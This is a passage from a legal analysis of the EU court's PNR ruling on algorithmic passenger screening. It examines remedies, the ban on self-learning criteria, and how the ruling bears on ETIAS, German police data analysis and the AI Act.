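An officer can drop a bad hit, but correcting the rule that produced it is harder. The rule will keep producing bad hits until someone changes it, and the PIU can't tell which rules to change unless it knows how earlier hits turned out. If the police do not report back, it has only its own officers' opinions. German authorities seem to renew their criteria. Of the 83 in use in October 2025, 66 had been running for less than a year, though one dated from December 2021. The government did not say whether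 results had prompted any of the changes.

### What the passenger can challenge

Before any lawsuit, the authorities must enable the person concerned to understand how the criteria, the programs applying them and the review criteria work (paragraph 210). This is so that the person can decide whether to go to court, for instance because they suspect discrimination. The authorities may keep the criteria themselves secret at this stage.

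It is difficult to explain how a rule works without disclosing it. An authority could perhaps tell a passenger that the route and method of payment were factors, and what the officer checked, without naming the routes or the exact combination. When the Commission asked how passengers exercise their rights, national authorities pointed to information on their websites. The court's standard is that a person must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts", and a general web page would hardly allow that.

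Once the case is in court, paragraph 211 requires that both the judge and the passenger be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and the operation of the programs. The passenger's access may be limited in the case of threats to State security, but the judge must still be able to examine everything. The EU court made no exception for a supplier's trade secrets, so an authority should not buy software whose workings it cannot show to a judge.

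The court also made no such exception for serious crime in general. A suspected drug courier should therefore be able to see the rule that flagged him, even if other traffickers then learn it too. Authorities will be tempted to stretch "State security" to avoid disclosing such rules, and the court did not define the term's limits here.

These remedies work best for someone whom the police have openly stopped. In 2024, German officers acted on 2,363 alerts for observation or covert checks, which are of little use if the traveller finds out. The many people whom a PIU flags and then clears are also unlikely to find out, because paragraphs 202 to 213 impose no duty to tell them. They have a right of access to their data and can contact the PIU's data protection officer, but they have little reason to do so if they don't know they were flagged.

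## Deciding whether the ruling reaches other police and border algorithms

Many member states have been slow to apply the ruling even to air passengers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued a first statement in December 2022 urging states to apply it consistently. In March 2025 the board still found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*. It advised states to reassess their selection of flights within the EU at least every six months as a rule, and said that no national law may set a general retention period longer than six months. Belgium's law still falls short on retention. Even the European Commission's web page *Passenger name record (PNR)*, which mentions the ruling, lists deletion after five years as a safeguard and omits the six-month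 limit. The board's 2025 statement covers passengers' right to an explanation of the criteria but does not discuss self-learning systems.

Governments began almost at once to look for ways to keep covering flights within the EU. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* reports that in September 2022 the Czech presidency of the Council, where the governments meet, saw "strong operational reasons" for continuing. One idea was a filter that would compare the data from all these flights with police databases and discard the false positives later. But the filter would still process everyone's data, which is what the court wanted to limit. Regulation (EU) 2025/13, adopted in December 2024, instead requires airlines to send API data to PIUs through a central EU router and sets criteria for selecting flights within the EU. The European Data Protection Board considers these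 criteria consistent with the ruling. The regulation deals with collecting and transferring data, so the PNR Directive still governs the screening.

Some governments also want data on other kinds of travel. The Council of the EU's *Travel information* (2025), a note by the Danish presidency, summarizes written answers from 17 delegations. Several wanted to make the existing rules work first, and many complained that states were applying the PNR Directive and the court's conditions differently. Most were open to covering other transport, especially ships, followed by long-distance trains and buses. The presidency also asked the Commission to consider using travel data for border management and migration. By January 2026 it had circulated a plan for a working group on maritime data, according to Statewatch, which warns that a new legal basis could sidestep the court's limit on purposes. A new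 law could avoid the limits in the directive's text, but it would still have to comply with the Charter.

The European Commission's second evaluation of the directive was due in mid-2026, but in September the Commission still described it as under way. There are therefore no official findings yet on how PIUs have changed their algorithms since the ruling. If the evaluation leads to new legislation, the ban on self-learning systems may depend partly on whether the new text keeps the word "pre-determined".

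### A test for other systems

Whether the ruling matters for another algorithm depends first on whether EU law applies, because the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. EU law usually applies to ordinary policing, since Directive (EU) 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive, governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* (Kuşkonmaz, 2026) explains that the directive also covers PIUs once they have received data from the airlines. An intelligence service that uses its own data to protect national security is normally outside EU law, so the ruling does not bind it directly. The Charter always binds EU bodies such as Europol, the EU's police agency. This could soon matter more, because a proposal described in Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing*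 (2026) would give Europol much wider access to personal data.

The next step is to check the statute that governs the system. If it requires named officials to define, test and approve each criterion, a program that changes the criteria without them breaks the law as clearly as it would if the statute used the word "pre-determined". The Law Enforcement Directive has no such requirement. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone, and it prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. Within those limits, a national law may let the police use criteria that a machine has learned.

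If the statute does not require fixed criteria, the main dispute about the ruling's reach is whether the Charter is enough by itself. The argument for a general standard is that the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 does not depend on how one directive describes its criteria. An opaque program can prevent a suspect from challenging a police decision just as it can prevent a passenger from doing so.

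The court's earlier cases support this view. Kuşkonmaz shows that the court first required specific, reliable and non-discriminatory criteria in its 2017 opinion on a draft passenger data agreement with Canada. It applied the same conditions to the automated analysis of phone and internet data in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), and to the PNR Directive in 2022. It has therefore already applied these safeguards to different kinds of surveillance. In the 2022 ruling, the court also extended its limits on processing passenger data from flights within the EU to other means of transport. Kuşkonmaz expects the ruling to affect how courts review algorithms under the Charter and to contribute to a wider debate about regulating them at the constitutional level.

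However, the ban on self-learning systems is newer than these safeguards. Kuşkonmaz treats Article 47 as a separate reason for the ban, but she describes self-learning systems as ones that train themselves on unlabelled data. That description is too narrow to use as a test. A model trained on labelled cases of known smugglers can be just as opaque, and it can change without review if someone sets it to retrain automatically.

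A government defending another system would argue that the court was only interpreting one directive. The judges relied first on the directive's wording and were more tentative about opacity. The system they considered also screens every passenger without suspicion. A program that helps detectives sort the files in a murder investigation affects far fewer people, and the officers already have a reason to look at those files.

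A later case suggests that where no statute requires fixed criteria, the court might respond to opacity by requiring an explanation rather than banning the technique. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests. The court based this on the GDPR, which does not govern police work.

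The narrower reading of the ban is therefore more convincing, although it gives other authorities little freedom. The duty to make a result understandable and open to challenge should apply wherever EU law protects the right to a remedy. The absolute ban on unreviewed changes needs support in the system's own statute. Without that support, a police force might lawfully use a model that updates itself, but only if it saved every version, could reconstruct the one that produced each result and explain that result to a judge, and had reviewers who understood the result well enough to reject it. Human review should be a condition for any system that searches a large population for a few offenders, whether or not it learns, because most of its hits are likely to be wrong.

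### ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is the system most similar to PNR screening. It will require travellers from visa-free countries to apply online and pay €20 before visiting most of Europe. In May 2026, the European Commission's *2026 State of Schengen Report* (2026) still described its launch as upcoming, but in August Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. In *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, Corry (2026) reports that the application portal was still closed in October and attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings. There was still no launch date by 17 October, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a 2026 launch unlikely.

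Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, ETIAS will compare each application with EU and international databases, a watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or other serious crime, and a set of screening rules. If it finds no match, it will issue the authorisation automatically. If it finds one, the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, first checks whether the match is correct. If it is, or if doubts remain, an official in a member state decides on the application. The official may not refuse someone automatically because of a screening rule and must assess the risk individually.

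The screening rules are profiles made up of "specific risk indicators". An indicator can combine an applicant's age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. The Commission defines the risks from sources such as statistics on overstays and refusals of entry, and the Central Unit turns them into indicators. In an invented example, the unit might flag men aged 20 to 30 from a particular city who work in construction, because many earlier visitors fitting that description overstayed.

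ETIAS is an EU system created by an EU regulation, so the Charter applies to it. The regulation's procedure for setting risk indicators also has much the same effect as the word "pre-determined" in the PNR Directive. The Central Unit must define the indicators, assess them before use, evaluate them afterwards and revise them, after consulting a board that includes representatives of the member states. A program that changed the indicators without the unit's involvement would violate this procedure. As with PNR criteria, the unit could probably let a model suggest indicators if its staff wrote the final versions.

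The content of the indicators is harder to defend. The court steered PIUs towards indicators based on conduct, but ETIAS indicators mostly describe who someone is and where they live. Some of these details, such as nationality and city, could be proxies for ethnic origin. The regulation prohibits indicators based solely on sex or age, and any indicator based on information revealing race, religion or other protected characteristics. An indicator can comply with the wording of these rules and still discriminate indirectly, which the court prohibited for PNR data.

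Thönnes and Vavoula wrote their 2023 essay on the ruling partly to work out its consequences for ETIAS. There is a strong case for applying the ruling's conditions on review and remedy to ETIAS. A refused applicant may appeal in the country that made the decision, and must be given the grounds for it. One precedent behind the court's remarks on remedies concerned a visa refusal, which is more like an ETIAS refusal than a hit on an airline passenger. A national judge would need to know which indicator produced the hit, even though Frontex staff wrote it.

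The limits on purpose do not carry over to ETIAS in the same way. Authorities may not use PNR data for border control, but ETIAS exists for border control and covers illegal immigration and epidemic risks as well as security. A lawyer challenging ETIAS could not rely on the PNR Directive's list of purposes alone, and would have to argue that profiling applicants for these purposes, with these indicators, goes further than strictly necessary.

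### Police data analysis in Germany

On 16 February 2023, eight months after the EU ruling, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided complaints against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the police to combine data from separate files and search it for connections. Hesse was already doing this with software from the American company Palantir. The court found that such analysis can reveal new information about people, including those the police have no reason to suspect, and therefore further interferes with their right to control their personal data.

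Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed automated data analysis by police but required the legislature to match the conditions for its use to the seriousness of the interference. That seriousness depends on the kind and amount of data and on what the software may do with them. Police need at least a sufficiently specific danger to a particularly important interest, such as someone's life, if the law permits broad analysis. A lower threshold may be enough when the law tightly restricts the data and methods. The Hesse and Hamburg provisions lacked an adequate threshold for the far-reaching analysis they allowed to prevent crime. The court declared Hamburg's void and let Hesse's continue under restrictions until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

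The German judges cited the EU ruling for the danger that a complex self-learning system may move away from its original human programming and become steadily harder to understand, so that the state loses control of it. They treated this danger as a factor that can make an interference with rights more serious, not as a reason to ban the technology. They also measured the laws against the German constitution, not the Charter. The EU court ruled out self-learning systems for passenger data, even in the fight against terrorism, but a German legislature may have some room to permit them for other uses if it sets a high enough threshold and adequate safeguards.

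Under the test above, EU law covers most German police work through the Law Enforcement Directive, but the directive does not require fixed criteria. The result depends on the state's police law and on what the software does. If a search tool shows that two suspects used the same car, a detective can check this fairly easily by opening the original records. A model that assigns people a risk score is much harder to justify, because nobody can verify the score by looking up a record.

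After the judgment, Hesse revised its law in 2023, Bavaria added a power to analyse police data in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg did the same in 2025. The federal interior ministry was also preparing similar powers for the federal police forces in 2025. Anyone assessing a German system needs the current version of the relevant police act, because the rules differ from state to state and keep changing.

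### The AI Act

Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, applies across many sectors and is more permissive than the ruling on several points. It defines AI systems broadly, but its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Act would therefore normally cover a model trained on old bookings but not a rule about cash tickets written by staff at a passenger information unit (PIU), although all the court's conditions would still apply to that rule.

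Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The prohibition covers only predictions about individuals, so it does not stop the police from predicting which streets will have the most burglaries.

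How the word "solely" applies to passengers is open to argument. Using a model to score an unknown traveller's booking is profiling, and at that point the police may have no fact connecting the traveller to a crime. A PIU would reply that an officer reviews the hit before anyone acts on it. But if the officer has only the score and the same booking data, it is unclear what the review adds. A PIU wanting to use a trained model would need to resolve this before asking whether the model met the court's conditions.

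Many other police and border systems are "high-risk", which means the Act allows them under conditions. They include AI that profiles people during criminal investigations and AI that assesses the security or migration risk posed by someone who wants to enter the EU. Developers must manage risks, test the quality of their data and build in logging. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. They must also register it, but entries for police and border uses go into a non-public section of the EU database.

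The Act conflicts most clearly with the ruling on systems that continue to learn while in use. It covers high-risk systems that do this and requires developers to reduce the risk that biased results will feed back into later ones. A system does not need a new assessment after a change that the developer planned in advance and included in the original assessment. A PIU could not rely on that exemption, because the court requires a person to review the new criteria or weights, and approving the method of learning beforehand would not meet that requirement.

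The Act does not override the stricter rule. According to its preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU legislation. A certificate of conformity therefore shows that a product meets the Act's requirements, but not that a PIU may use it on passenger data. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data to test for bias under strict conditions, but the PNR Directive still forbids PIUs to process PNR data that reveal a passenger's ethnic origin.

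The high-risk rules for police and border systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a buyer can't rely on either date without checking the current text. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems already in use. For AI components of large EU databases, including ETIAS, that enter service before August 2027, the deadline was the end of 2030. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. None of these delays applies to the court's conditions for PNR data, which already bind every PIU.
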